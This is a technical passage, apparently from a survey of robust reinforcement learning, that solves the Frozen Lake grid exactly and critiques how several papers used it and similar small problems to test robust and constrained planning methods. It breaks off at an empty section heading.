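Frozen Lake is a small grid of ice with holes in it. The player has to cross from one corner to the opposite one, but she often slips in a direction she did not choose. Falling into a hole ends the game. Unlike the walker on a chain, she can choose among several routes.

### The rules and the exact solution

The *Frozen Lake* page of Gymnasium, a software library of standard test problems, gives the current rules. The player starts in the top left corner of a 4x4 map with four holes and tries to reach the bottom right corner. Each turn she chooses left, right, up or down. By default, she moves in the chosen direction or one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability 1/3. If a move would take her off the map, she stays where she is. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and the episode ends when she reaches the goal or falls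 in a hole.

Without discounting or a step limit, the value of a cell is the chance of reaching the goal from it. The table gives the highest possible chance for each cell and an intended direction of movement that achieves it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start, ← 14/17 | ↑ 14/17 | ↑ 14/17 | ↑ 14/17 |
| Row 2 | ← 14/17 | hole | ← 9/17 | hole |
| Row 3 | ↑ 14/17 | ↓ 14/17 | ← 13/17 | hole |
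| Row 4 | hole | → 15/17 | ↓ 16/17 | goal |

The best policy often aims the player at a wall. A move can go forwards or slip to either side, but never backwards, so a player who aims directly away from a hole cannot fall into it. In row 2, column 1, the hole is on her right, so she aims left at the wall and stays put, slides up or slides down, each with probability 1/3. In row 3, column 1, the hole is below her, so she aims up, and a slip to the right takes her towards the goal.

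The trick works in every cell that borders a single hole. It fails only in row 2, column 3, which has holes to its left and right. Aiming up or down there carries a 2/3 chance of slipping into a hole. The safest choice is to aim at one of the holes, which makes the other unreachable and cuts the risk to 1/3.

The agent cannot be sure of avoiding the corridor. In row 3, column 2, the only action with no risk of falling into a hole is down, and the agent then slips right with probability 1/3. In the cell to the right, the only such action is left, and the agent then slips up into the corridor with probability 1/3.

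These facts are enough to solve the map. In the top row, the left column and row 3, column 2, the player can wander without danger until she leaves by way of row 3, column 3 or row 4, column 2. All these cells therefore have the same value, w. Let A be the value of row 3, column 3, B of row 4, column 2, C of row 4, column 3, and D of the corridor. Then

w = (A + B)/2

B = (w + C)/2

C = (1 + B)/2

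D = (w + A)/3

A = (w + D + C)/3

The equation for C, for instance, comes from aiming down at the bottom wall. The player stays where she is, slips left to B or slips right into the goal. Since staying changes nothing, the value of C is the average of the values of B and the goal. The solution is w = 14/17, or about 82%.

A player who always aims at the next cell on the shortest route to the goal, going down the left side and then right, succeeds much less often, only about 4.5% of the time.

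### What a step limit costs

The safe policy in the table takes about 49 steps per episode on average, although the goal is only six steps from the start. Gymnasium stops the 4x4 game after 100 steps, which cuts some of these episodes short.

ZhiqingXiao (2021), a contributor to OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, calculated the best success rate under the step limit in *FrozenLake*. Working backwards from the last permitted step gave about 74%. The library had counted the problem as solved at 78%, a score no learner could have reached on average. The maintainers lowered the threshold. The best policy under a limit also depends on how many steps remain, since a player who is nearly out of time has nothing to lose by taking risks.

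The 8x8 map has ten holes but is safer. No hole touches the top row, so the player can start by aiming up at the top wall, which moves her left or right at random but never down. Once she reaches the last column, she aims right at the side wall, which moves her up or down at random but never left into the two holes that border the column. She is certain to reach the goal eventually, so the best success rate without a step limit is 1.

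This walk takes 168 moves on average, 84 along each side, and Gymnasium stops the 8x8 game after 200. Faster safe routes exist, because the player can aim right in the parts of the top rows away from the holes. Even so, ZhiqingXiao found that the best success rate within 200 steps is about 91%, while the library's threshold had been 99%. The other 9% of games fail only because of the step limit. A learner that scores 85% on this map may therefore be running out of steps rather than falling into holes, and the score alone does not show which.

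### Four meanings of "slippery"

Current versions of Gymnasium let the user set the probability of moving in the chosen direction, and the rest is split equally between the two sides. An older version of the page shows that Gymnasium then offered only a switch for turning slipping on or off, so researchers who wanted another kind of ice had to program it themselves. They did so in different ways, and at least four kinds of slip are now in use:

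- The player slides sideways, as in Gymnasium.
- A uniformly random action replaces the chosen one.
- The player moves in the opposite direction.
- The player lands somewhere in the rings of cells around her.

"Slip" can mean different things even within one software library. In EnvPool's *toy text* documentation, an agent that slips on a chain takes the opposite transition, while an agent on the slippery version of a cliff-walking grid moves in the intended direction or either perpendicular direction with equal probability.

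The differences matter because aiming away from holes works only if the player never moves backwards. A random replacement sends the player straight back one time in four, a reversal always does, and a slip into the surrounding ring can, because the ring includes the cell behind the player.

An exact calculation on the 4x4 map assumes that the player moves where she aims except when a disturbance occurs, with probability 0.2, and that there is no step limit. The last column applies the policy from the earlier table, which is optimal for Gymnasium's default ice.

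| Disturbance | Best possible success rate | Policy for the default ice |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways slip | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Random replacement | 78% | 2% |
| Reversal | 100% | 0% |

Under reversals, the player should aim past a hole rather than away from it, so that she moves along a line that does not contain the hole. Every cell on the map has such a line, so a perfect score is possible. The policy for the default ice instead aims away from holes. In row 2, column 1, it aims left at the wall, so the player stands still until a reversal pushes her into the hole on her right. The same happens in row 1, column 2, and every route out of the start leads to one of these two cells.

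A policy that is safe under reversals and takes the shortest route to the goal does nearly as badly on the default ice, where it succeeds only about 3% of the time. Two papers that both report robustness to slipping may therefore have tested conflicting abilities.

Varying only the probability of slipping sideways is a weak test of robustness. When the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.2, 1/3 or 0.4, the best success rates on the 4x4 map are 80%, 82% and 85%, respectively, and the same policy is optimal in all three cases. Without a discount or a step limit, a planner that assumes the wrong probability in this range still performs optimally, so a robust method cannot do better.

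### Panaganti and Kalathil's test on the 8x8 map

Panaganti and Kalathil tested their robust value iteration on the 8x8 map as well as on the gambler's problem. In their nominal model, the player moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.4. They used a radius of 0.7 for the total variation set and 0.35 for the chi-square set. At test time they lowered the probability of moving in the chosen direction to 0.2 and replaced some of the player's actions with random ones. For each probability of a random action, they plotted the share of 1,000 games that each policy won. The robust policies did consistently better than the ordinary one, and with enough samples the learned policies came close to the exact robust policy.

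If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two sideways directions, lowering the probability of moving in the chosen direction from 0.4 to 0.2 at test time leaves the walk along the edges as safe as before. It also shortens the walk from an average of 187 moves to 140, because the player moves along a wall only when she slips.

The random actions make the test hard. If a share ε of actions is random, the player moves in the direction opposite to the one she chose with probability ε/4, whichever direction that was. On the edge route this matters in the two cells of the last column that border holes. Even if the rest of the route were safe, a player who aims right in those cells would get past them about 83% of the time when 10% of actions are random, and 51% of the time when 40% are.

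An ordinary planner does not account for random actions. In the nominal model, a player who stands beside a hole and aims away from it is perfectly safe, so the plan gains nothing by keeping her further away. A policy that stays further from the holes, for whatever reason, will do better once random actions begin.

The chi-square result is harder to explain with the theory, however. The nominal model gives backward moves zero probability, and so does every model in a chi-square set of any radius. The chi-square policy therefore did well against an error that its guarantee did not cover.

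Without discounting, the chi-square set should not change the optimal value. Reducing the probability of a sideways slip from 0.3 to zero takes a chi-square distance of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, which is more than the radius of 0.35. The worst case can therefore slow the walk along the edges but cannot stop it, so the robust value stays at 1. Any difference between the robust and the ordinary policy must come from discounting or from how the program chooses between equally good actions.

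### A radius larger than the maximum

Panaganti and Kalathil also searched for the best total variation radius. They computed the exact robust policy for each radius from 0.1 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1 and played 1,000 games with each policy on the test lake, where between 10% and 50% of actions were random. The policy for a radius of 1.2 won the most games at every level of randomness.

Their paper defines total variation with a factor of one half, as in the table of distances given earlier, so the distance can never exceed 1. Every radius of 1 or more therefore gives the same set, which contains every possible distribution. A radius of 1.2 could outperform a radius of 1.1 or 1.3 only by chance.

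The program probably left out the factor of one half. In their conference slides from March 2022, Panaganti and Kalathil label the Frozen Lake plot "ℓ1 uncertainty set". The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance and has a maximum of 2. A search up to 1.6 makes sense on that scale, and a radius of 1.2 would be a total variation radius of 0.6.

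That reading still leaves a difficulty. In the nominal model, no move enters the goal with probability above 0.4. If the reward comes with arrival at the goal, a total variation radius of 0.4 or more lets the worst case remove that probability. All policies then tie at a robust value of zero, as in Dam and colleagues' test with a planning coin of 0.4. The main experiment's radius of 0.7 meets this threshold under the printed definition, and the best radius of 1.2 meets it under either definition. The policies could still differ if the program gave each action its nominal average reward, which the worst case could not remove. The paper and the slides do not resolve this.

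The radius is also a poor measure of how much uncertainty the test required. All the test models lie within a total variation distance of 0.2 of the nominal one, because most of the change is the drop from 0.4 to 0.2 in the chosen direction. The best radius is at least three times that distance. Panaganti and Kalathil chose it by playing on the test lake, so its success does not show that a designer could have picked it in advance.

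### Learning on one lake and playing on another

Getting near the goal is one of the main difficulties of Frozen Lake, but a learner that can sample any cell at will avoids this difficulty. In *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a learner that must play complete episodes in the training environment. Their algorithm, ORBIT, adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, as RVI-f does. ORBIT is also a baseline in Ghosh and colleagues' gambler experiment.

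He et al.'s theory concerns states that the learner seldom visits in training but would often visit in the worst case. They measure this mismatch by dividing the probability of being in a state under the worst-case model by its probability under the training model, and taking the largest such ratio over all policies, steps and states. Their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of this ratio, as does a lower bound that holds for every algorithm. They also show that some problems require exponentially many episodes if the ratio is not limited.

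He et al. compared six robust learners with an ordinary one on the default Frozen Lake map. During training, the player moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.9 and slides to each side with probability 0.05. Each learner gets 1,000 episodes of up to 25 steps. At test time, each action is reversed with a probability between 0 and 0.3. Three of the robust learners used uncertainty sets with a fixed radius, based on total variation, KL and chi-square. The other three replaced the radius with a penalty that grows with the distance from the training model. Over 20 repetitions, the robust learners did better than the ordinary one in most cases.

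Here, too, most of the uncertainty sets exclude the error in the test: a reversed move never happens in training, so only the total variation set can contain it. A reversal with probability P changes the training model by 0.9P in total variation, so the chosen radius of 0.15 covers reversal probabilities up to about 0.17, roughly half of the tested range.

On the 4x4 map, a KL set may even favour the wrong choice. With only 25 steps, waiting for a sideways slip is too slow, because a player who aims at the wall in row 2, column 1 needs ten moves on average just to leave the cell. She has to walk down the left side and accept a small risk. In row 3, column 2, she has a hole directly above her. Aiming down is safe in training, whereas aiming right has a 5% chance of slipping into the hole. At a KL radius of 0.15, the worst case raises that 5% to about 21% and leaves the risk of aiming down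 at zero, so the robust planner favours aiming down even more strongly. But if one action in five is reversed at test time, aiming down leads into the hole 18% of the time.

Some of the advantage may instead come from exploration. He and colleagues tuned the exploration bonus separately for each version, and chose one ten times as large for the KL and chi-square sets as for the ordinary learner. With a single reward at the far corner and only 1,000 episodes, a larger bonus could improve the policy whether or not the planner is robust. The fairest comparison is between the ordinary learner and the version with the total variation set, which used the same bonus and has a radius that covers part of the test.

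### Searching ahead on larger lakes

Two studies from 2026 use bigger grids to measure speed as well as robustness. Massas and Indelman (2026), in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, plan one move at a time with Monte-Carlo tree search, as Dam and colleagues did on the gambler's problem. The search may not sample every outcome, so their planner, CAR-MCTS, tracks the total probability of the unsampled ones. It assigns these outcomes the lowest possible reward to get a lower bound on each action's robust value, and the highest possible reward to get an upper bound. The planner drops an action once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound, and it stops early if only one action remains.

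In their experiments, a slip can move the player to any of several rings of cells around her. She reaches the intended cell with probability 1 minus the slip probability, and the rest is shared among the rings, up to a chosen width. With one ring, each of the eight neighbouring cells receives an eighth of the slip probability. With eight rings, a slip can carry her eight cells away, and if a hole next to her lies in the path, she falls into it. The uncertainty set uses total variation but can only reweight cells that the ring model already reaches. This restriction matters little here because the rings include nearly all nearby cells, and the hole behind the player is always a possible outcome.

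The main comparison used a 16x16 lake with a true slip probability of 0.05, while the planners assumed values from 0.01 to 0.6. The radius was always large enough to include the true lake. With an 11-move lookahead, CAR-MCTS kept a nearly maximal return up to an assumed slip probability of 0.5, while performance deteriorated sharply for Dam and colleagues' robust search and for UCT, the standard tree search, which does not account for model error. CAR-MCTS also deteriorated at 0.6.

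This result probably comes more from efficient tree search than from robustness. CAR-MCTS uses bounds to direct a small number of simulations to the actions that could still be best. In nearly all of these tests, the real lake is less slippery than the planner's model of it, and a robust planner assumes one that is worse still, so robustness should hurt performance or at best make no difference. Testing CAR-MCTS with a radius of zero would separate the two explanations, but Massas and Indelman compare CAR-MCTS only with other planners.

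Their experiment on ring width fits this explanation. They reduced the number of rings from eight to one and repeated a test in which the planners looked three moves ahead, with 500 random seeds for each setting. Several competing planners improved substantially, whereas CAR-MCTS hardly changed. A narrow slip has few outcomes, so a handful of samples covers most of them, and poor sampling hurts the other methods less. CAR-MCTS's apparent robustness to slipping therefore comes partly from its ability to cope with many possible next cells.

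The number of next cells also determines which exact method is fastest. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) computes worst-case probabilities of meeting logical requirements, such as eventually reaching a goal or returning to a safe condition again and again. On Frozen Lake the requirement is to reach the goal, so the quantity computed is the undiscounted probability of reaching it, like the 14/17 above, but for the worst model in the set.

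Asadi and colleagues compare two ways of finding the worst case. An uncertainty set with flat sides has a finite number of corners, and the worst case for a given action always lies at one of them. The older method lists all the corners and treats the choice between them as an opponent's move in a game. Their new method finds the worst case by linear programming, without listing the corners.

The number of corners can grow very quickly with the number of possible next states. If the set limits how far each single probability may change, and no probability reaches zero, a move with 3 possible next states has 6 corners, a move with 10 has 252, and a move with 20 has 184,756. On Gymnasium's ice, a move never has more than three possible next cells, so listing the corners was about ten times faster than linear programming on Frozen Lake and could handle grids of more than 10,000 cells. On the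 two other benchmarks, randomly generated problems and a warehouse that orders stock, the number of next states grew with the size of the problem. There the listing method exceeded the two-minute time limit at a few hundred states, while the new method solved problems several times larger.

A researcher who timed the two methods only on Frozen Lake would have chosen the wrong one for the warehouse. Any other speed comparison on this grid could mislead in the same way, because a real robot usually has far more than three possible next positions.

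### A detour against a fall

Unlike the gambler's problem and the chains, Frozen Lake offers a choice between a slow, safe route and a fast one that may end in irreversible failure. The discount factor determines how much the safe route's extra steps reduce its value. On the 4x4 map, the safe policy takes so long that a factor of 0.99 lowers the value of the start from 0.82 without discounting to 0.54, and a factor of 0.9 lowers it to 0.07.

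The discount factor also changes the preferred action. In row 1, column 3, directly above the corridor between the two holes, the player can aim up and go back around the left side, or aim left and possibly slip into the corridor, which is dangerous but short. The optimal policy aims up with a discount factor of 0.99 and left with 0.9. An effect of discounting can therefore look like robustness, as in the gambler's problem.

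Like RiverSwim, the grid tests whether a solver can handle a worst case that differs from state to state. In row 3, column 3, the worst case pushes the player up towards the corridor. In row 4, column 2, it also pushes her up, but only back to a safe cell. In row 4, column 3, it pushes her left, away from the goal.

However, a low score can mean either that a learner takes too many risks or that it has never found the reward. A player who chooses directions at random on the 4x4 map reaches the goal about once in 72 episodes and gets no reward in the others, so a learner may go through many episodes before it has any evidence that the goal exists. Massas and Indelman avoid this by giving small rewards that rise as the player approaches the goal, but these rewards also change which policy is best.

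The standard reward does not distinguish falling into a hole from running out of time, since both give zero reward. Versions of the grid with a separate penalty for falling do. On the ordinary map, a tester can partly tell these failures apart by recording how each failed episode ended. Falls suggest a policy that does not account well for slipping, while episodes that reach the step limit suggest one that is too cautious or has not yet learned where to go.

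## Constraints and model uncertainty tested together

A drone that must get home before its battery dies has to do so even if the simulator misjudged the wind. Its designer therefore needs a policy that meets a constraint under every model in an uncertainty set. Sun and colleagues state this joint problem as

maximise over π the value min over P of V_r(π, P), subject to min over P of V_c(π, P) ≥ d

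Here V_r is the reward value of policy π under model P, V_c is its utility value, and d is the threshold. Most of the difficulty comes from the formula having two separate minimisations.

### One policy, two worst cases

For the robot with two battery levels, it makes no difference whether the worst case is found separately for reward and for availability for errands. Faster draining lowers both, so the worst drain rate is 0.75 for each. The joint problem is then an ordinary constrained problem at that rate.

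In one example, a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step at its workbench and a utility of 1 for each step at an inspection point. At the bench it can stay or try to set off for the inspection point. The designer knows only that an attempt to set off succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 1. If the attempt fails, the robot stays at the bench. It always returns from the inspection point to the bench on the next step. The robot starts at the bench, the discount factor is 0.8, and the utility value must be at least 0.5.

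Reward is lowest under the model in which every attempt succeeds, because the robot is then away from the bench most often, while utility is lowest under the model in which only a quarter of attempts succeed. If the robot sets off with probability 5/9 whenever it is at the bench, its worst-case reward value is 3.46 and its worst-case utility value is exactly 0.5. Every step gives 1 in either reward or utility, so the two values add up to 5 under any single model in the set, but the two worst-case values add up to only 3.96.

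This breaks the usual device of adding a weighted utility to the reward, which gives a combined signal r + λc. With an uncertainty set, the worst-case value of the combined signal can exceed the weighted sum of the two robust values:

min V_r + λ min V_c ≤ min (V_r + λ V_c)

Robust value iteration on the combined signal computes the right-hand side, where the worst case comes from a single model. The joint problem requires the left-hand side, which no single robust Bellman equation gives.

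### Visit frequencies that do not average

The second problem is that a standard proof about primal-dual methods no longer holds. For each weight λ, these methods find the highest possible score V_r + λ(V_c − d), and they look for the weight that minimizes this highest score. The duality gap is the difference between that minimum and the true constrained optimum. In an ordinary constrained MDP with some slack in the constraint, the gap is zero. The standard proof relies on the visit counts x(s,a) from the linear program for the battery robot. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their visit counts, so the set of possible counts is convex.

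Wang, Miao and Zou give a small example in which this fails. In state 1, action a leads to state 2 and gives no reward, while action b leads to state 3 and gives a reward of 2. States 2 and 3 both lead back to state 1 and give a reward of 1. The example uses a contamination set, under which an adversary sends the agent to the lowest-valued state with probability δ.

With a discount factor of 0.8 and δ = 0.25, if the agent always chooses a, state 1 has the lowest value because the next reward there is 0. The adversary therefore keeps sending the agent there, and state 1 receives 62.5% of all discounted visits. If the agent always chooses b, state 1 has the highest value, so the adversary avoids it and its share is 50%. The share is also 62.5% for any policy that chooses a more than half the time, and 50% for any policy that chooses a less than half the time. It can fall between these values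 only when the policy chooses a exactly half the time, because all three states then have the same value.

The average of the two pure policies' frequencies gives state 1 a share of 56.25%, with 31.25% for action a and 25% for action b. Only a policy that chooses a with probability 0.56 has those proportions. But 0.56 is above one half, so state 1's actual share under that policy is 62.5%. No policy has the average frequencies, and the set is not convex. (The frequencies that Wang and colleagues print are those for δ = 0, which give state 1 the same share under both policies. The corrected figures support the same conclusion.)

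The example has no utility and no threshold, so it cannot contain a duality gap. It only rules out one way of proving that the gap is zero, and another proof might still have existed.

### A problem that no weight solves

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, settled the question with a two-state example in which the gap is strictly positive. The inspection robot has the same structure as their example, with one action that stays and one that leaves with an uncertain probability. Its numbers reveal where a gap comes from:

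| Probability of setting off | Worst-case reward | Worst-case utility | Reward + 2.67 × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 5/9 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 4.79 |
| 1 | 2.78 | 0.83 | 5.00 |

Among policies that depend only on the current state, setting off with probability 5/9 is the best that meets the threshold of 0.5, since setting off more often lowers the reward. The robot should never set off at weights below 2.67 and always set off at weights above it. At 2.67 these two policies tie, and both score higher than setting off with probability 5/9. The constrained optimum is therefore not a maximiser at any weight, whereas for the battery robot it was one of many maximisers at the right weight. The dual problem returns a value of 3.67, which is 0.21 more than the constrained optimum achieves.

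The robot can close this gap by choosing at random, once at the outset, either to always set off (with probability 0.6) or to never do so. Its worst-case values are then 3.67 and 0.5. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* mentions earlier work by Zhang and colleagues that restores strong duality by allowing such an ensemble of policies. The drawback is that nobody inspects the robot in two runs out of five.

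Memory can also help, as shown by the four-state example Ganguly and Ghosh use to prove their result about policies based only on the current state. The agent first moves to one of two states with equal probability. One gives a reward of 1 and the other a utility of 1. Both lead to a last state, where the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a utility of 1. The threshold is 1. An agent that remembers its route can choose whichever of the two it has not yet received, so it ends with 1 of each, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the first move.

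Without memory, the agent must fix a probability of choosing utility in the last state. If the first move can be as uneven as 60 to 40 in either direction, it adds only 0.4 utility in the worst case, so the agent must choose utility at least 60% of the time to meet the constraint. The worst-case reward is then at most 0.8, with 0.4 from the first move and 0.4 from the last choice. This is 0.2 less than an agent with memory achieves. There is no loss if the first move is certain to be even.

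This is why their algorithm, RCVI, tracks the remaining budget. The number of samples needed for their guarantee grows as SAH⁵/ε², where H is the length of an episode. A known bound for robust problems without a constraint has the same order, so tracking the budget increases computing time without changing the order of the number of samples.

As printed, though, RCVI chooses actions to meet the remaining budget from every state it reaches, which is stricter than a threshold on the expected total. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent a utility of 1 or 0, and the agent then chooses between a reward of 1 and a utility of 0.5. The coin alone meets a threshold of 0.5 on average, so the best policy always takes the reward. RCVI takes the utility when the coin gives 0, so its average reward is only 0.5, even with no model uncertainty. On the four-state example, the stricter rule happens to be optimal.

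### The robust primal-dual method

Wang and colleagues kept the weight despite the missing proof. Their method alternates between two small steps. The first lowers the weight when the worst-case utility is above the threshold and raises it when the utility is below. The second moves the policy in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of the two robust values. Each robust value has its own worst-case model, so the method works with the left-hand side of the inequality above.

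The method provably comes within ε of a stationary point, where neither step changes much, after on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations. If the weight ends below a preset cap, the policy also misses the threshold by at most a small multiple of ε. The theorem does not guarantee that the policy is the best one.

In the inspection robot problem, the correct policy sets off with probability 5/9. At a weight of about 2.37, this is a stationary point of the score, but nearby probabilities all score higher. If the weight changes slowly, the policy steps lead away from 5/9. If the weight reacts quickly to every violation, it works like a penalty and can hold the policy there. Ma and colleagues therefore caution that a duality gap does not rule out convergence to the optimum.

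Wang and colleagues compared their robust method with two others. One was an ordinary primal-dual method that ignores model error. The other, based on two earlier papers, evaluated policies robustly but improved them with the ordinary update. The main tests were the 8x8 Frozen Lake, a taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger on a 5x5 map, and Garnet, a family of randomly generated MDPs. Both robust methods met the constraint in the worst case, and the ordinary one did not. The ordinary method earned the most reward because it broke the constraint, and the new method earned more than the other robust one.

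On Frozen Lake, however, the worst case for reward is also the worst case for utility. The player receives a reward of 20 and a utility of 1 at the goal, a random utility between 0 and 1 for other moves, and neither signal in a hole. Neither signal is ever negative, so a hole is the worst place for both, and the adversary always chooses one, whatever the policy. If a fall ends the game, each step has an extra probability δ of ending it, so the joint problem is an ordinary constrained problem with a discount factor of γ(1−δ) in place of γ. It could be solved exactly with the linear program for constrained MDPs.

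Garnet and the taxi are better tests, although they look less like safety problems. Their utilities are random and unrelated to the rewards, so the state with the lowest reward value will rarely also have the lowest utility value. In Wang and colleagues' version of the 40-node chain, choosing to move right leads towards the bonus and also earns utility at every step, wherever a disruption sends the agent, so model error puts the constraint at little risk.

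For each method, Wang and colleagues ran the algorithm, stored the policy from every iteration and then estimated each policy's robust values 30 times. The error bands in their plots therefore show only how noisy these estimates are, not how much the result would vary if the training started again. The exact values were also available for tables this small.

### Improve first, then project

Sun and colleagues dropped the weight altogether. Their algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), repeats four operations, where π_k is the current policy:

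1. Find the worst-case model for the reward of π_k, by moving the transition probabilities step by step in the direction that lowers its value.
2. Under that model, find the policy with the largest predicted gain in reward among those close to π_k. "Close" means that the average KL distance between the two policies' action probabilities is at most η. This neighbourhood is the trust region.
3. Find the worst-case model for the utility of π_k in the same way.
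4. If the improved policy is predicted to fall below the threshold under that second model, replace it with the nearest policy that is not.

Constrained Policy Optimization, an older method, improves the policy and enforces the constraint in one step. That step has no solution when the current policy is so far from meeting the constraint that no policy inside the trust region meets it. Using two separate steps avoids this problem because the projection is allowed to leave the trust region.

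The prediction in the second operation holds the worst-case model fixed while the policy changes, even though the worst-case model depends on the policy. This matters little for a small step if the worst-case model is unique, because the slope of the minimum then equals the slope at the minimising model. It matters more when models tie for worst, as they do in the three-state example under the policy that chooses each action half the time, because the worst-case model then jumps.

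If π_k meets the constraint, Sun and colleagues prove that the next policy satisfies

V_r(π_{k+1}) − V_r(π_k) ≥ −C_r √(η/2)

V_c(π_{k+1}) ≥ d − ε − C_c √(η/2)

where V_r and V_c now denote robust values and ε is the error in estimating the worst-case utility, which can be close to zero in a table. The constants are

C_r = M/(1−γ) × [2√A/(1−γ)² + 2γe_r/(1−γ)]

and the same expression for C_c with 3√A in place of 2√A and e_c in place of e_r. A is the number of actions. M is the largest ratio between the visit frequencies that two models in the set give the same state, and e_r and e_c measure how much the new policy's actions differ in value from the old one's. If π_k violates the constraint, η gives way to a larger quantity that grows with the size of the violation.

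Sun and colleagues describe the first line as a guarantee of reward improvement, but its right-hand side is negative, so it only limits how far the reward can fall in one iteration. The limit is also very loose. With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, M = 1 and a trust region of η = 0.01, the first term alone allows the reward value to fall by 200, although no value can exceed 10. The corresponding term for utility allows a shortfall of 300. Reducing the 200 to 0.1 would require an η of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, and the policy would barely change. The theorem therefore cannot explain why RCPO met its constraints in practice.

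### Three tabular tests

Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on all three small problems, with KL sets and five independent runs each. They compared it with PCPO and robust value iteration. PCPO, the non-robust method from which RCPO takes its projection, enforces the constraint under the nominal model but does not account for model error. Robust value iteration does not account for the constraint.

| Problem | Radius | Threshold | RCPO met it | PCPO met it | Robust value iteration met it |
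|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler, target 16 | 0.10 | 2.5 | Yes | No | No |
| 40-node chain | 0.15 | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4x4 Frozen Lake | 0.10 | 0.7 | Yes | No | No |

In the gambler's problem, the nominal chance of heads is 0.6 and reaching the target earns a reward of 10. RCPO earned nearly as much reward as robust value iteration, whose reward is an upper limit for any constrained method. Sun and colleagues conclude that RCPO achieves the optimal reward while respecting the constraint.

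The constraint may not have reduced performance, though. At this radius the robust gambler should finish quickly, and at some balances, such as 6 units, several stakes are equally good. Robust value iteration picks one of these without regard to utility, so whether it breaks the threshold could depend on how the program resolves ties. Choosing among the tied stakes by their utility might satisfy the constraint without reducing performance. The paper says that utilities vary with balance and stake but doesn't list them, so readers can't check this.

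Even the method that ignores the constraint satisfied it on the chain, so the chain tested only reward. PCPO settled on a worse policy, while RCPO improved about as fast as robust value iteration. Robustness probably does not explain this difference. Under the earlier assumptions about this chain, robust value iteration meets the threshold only if it always goes right, and always going right is then also the best policy under the nominal model. An exact method that ignored model error would find the same policy, so PCPO's shortfall must come from its optimisation.

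Frozen Lake is the most convincing of the three results, because both baselines broke the constraint. RCPO also earned more reward than PCPO, so in that comparison it did not trade reward for safety. The goal gives a reward of 200 and some cells give a utility of 1. A player who falls into a hole stays there and gets no more of either, so a policy that avoids holes better improves both. How much reward and utility conflict elsewhere on the map depends on which cells give utility, and the paper does not list them.

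The choice of baselines limits all three tests. Each baseline is designed to handle either constraints or model uncertainty, so a method that attempts both starts with an advantage. Sun and colleagues criticise the robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues for allowing constraint violations during training, but they do not run it. They also leave out the simplest competitor, PCPO trained on a deliberately pessimistic model, such as a coin that lands heads 38% of the time. Where the same model is the worst case for both reward and utility, that baseline would solve the joint problem.

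### Replacing the sum with a maximum

*Efficient Policy Optimization* (2025), by Ganguly, Ghosh, Panaganti and Wierman, uses costs instead of utilities and avoids adding the two robust values in another way. Its algorithm, RNPG, minimises

max { J₀/λ, J₁ − b }

J₀ is the worst-case value of the main objective (written as a cost), J₁ is the worst-case constraint cost, and b is the budget. When the policy is well over budget, the second term is larger and the next step reduces the constraint cost. When the policy is within budget, the second term is zero or negative and the next step improves the objective. Each step therefore uses one robust value and one worst-case model.

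The constant λ determines how large the violation can be. With λ = 2/((1−γ)ε), the optimum of this formula exceeds the budget by at most ε. The experiments used λ = 50 and γ = 0.99, so the excess is guaranteed to be at most 4, on budgets of 42 for the river and 55 for the lake. If the designer knows that the best policy satisfies the constraint with some slack, a suitable λ removes the violation, and the method needs on the order of 1/ε² iterations instead of 1/ε⁴.

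The main baseline was EPIRC-PGS, which sets a target for the objective, searches for a policy that reaches it within budget, and adjusts the target by binary search. The other baseline, RPPG, minimises the same maximum as RNPG but limits each policy update by squared distance instead of KL distance.

One of the test problems is a modified 4x4 Frozen Lake. The player moves in her chosen direction with probability 1/2 and in each of the other three with probability 1/6, so she can slip backwards. (As printed, the transition table sends a player who chooses right to the left, presumably by mistake.) The rewards and costs are:

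| Cell | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 0 |
| Frozen cell | 0 | 0.3 |
| Obstacle | 0.01 | 1 |
| Any other cell | 0.05 | 0 |

All three methods stayed within the budget, and RNPG earned the most reward. In the table, the cell with the highest reward has zero cost, and the cells with the highest cost give almost no reward. The budget was probably easy to meet because the player gains little by taking risks. At a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 55 allows an average cost of 0.55 per step. Even if every other cell had a cost of 0.3, the player would have to spend more than a third of her time on obstacles to exceed the budget.

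The obstacles also change at random, at every iteration according to one passage and at every episode according to another. A policy based only on the player's position cannot steer around obstacles that move between episodes, so it has limited control over its cost.

The methods differed much more clearly on the constrained river with six islands, where reward and cost do conflict. Only RNPG ended within budget. RPPG went slightly over, and EPIRC-PGS earned the most reward by going well over.

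RNPG also completed 1,000 policy updates faster than EPIRC-PGS. At a discount factor of 0.99, it took 160 seconds on the modified lake, against 561 for EPIRC-PGS, and 49 seconds on the river, against 229. These times don't show how quickly each method reached a given quality. EPIRC-PGS divided its updates among ten targets, 100 for each, while RNPG used all 1,000 on one objective. Some of the violations on the river may have occurred only because EPIRC-PGS needed to run longer.

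The paper describes its uncertainty parameter as a KL radius and sets it to 0.02 on the lake. But the printed procedure uses it as a penalty weight on departures from the nominal model, multiplying each nominal probability by exp(V/0.02) and rescaling. A difference of only 0.1 in value between two neighbouring cells then shifts the odds by a factor of about 150. With a true radius of 0.02, the worst case could raise a slip probability of 1/6 to only about 0.25. If the program follows the printed procedure, a smaller parameter means a larger uncertainty set, and the results are not comparable with those at a radius of 0.1 in Sun and colleagues' tests.

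### Penalties that switch off

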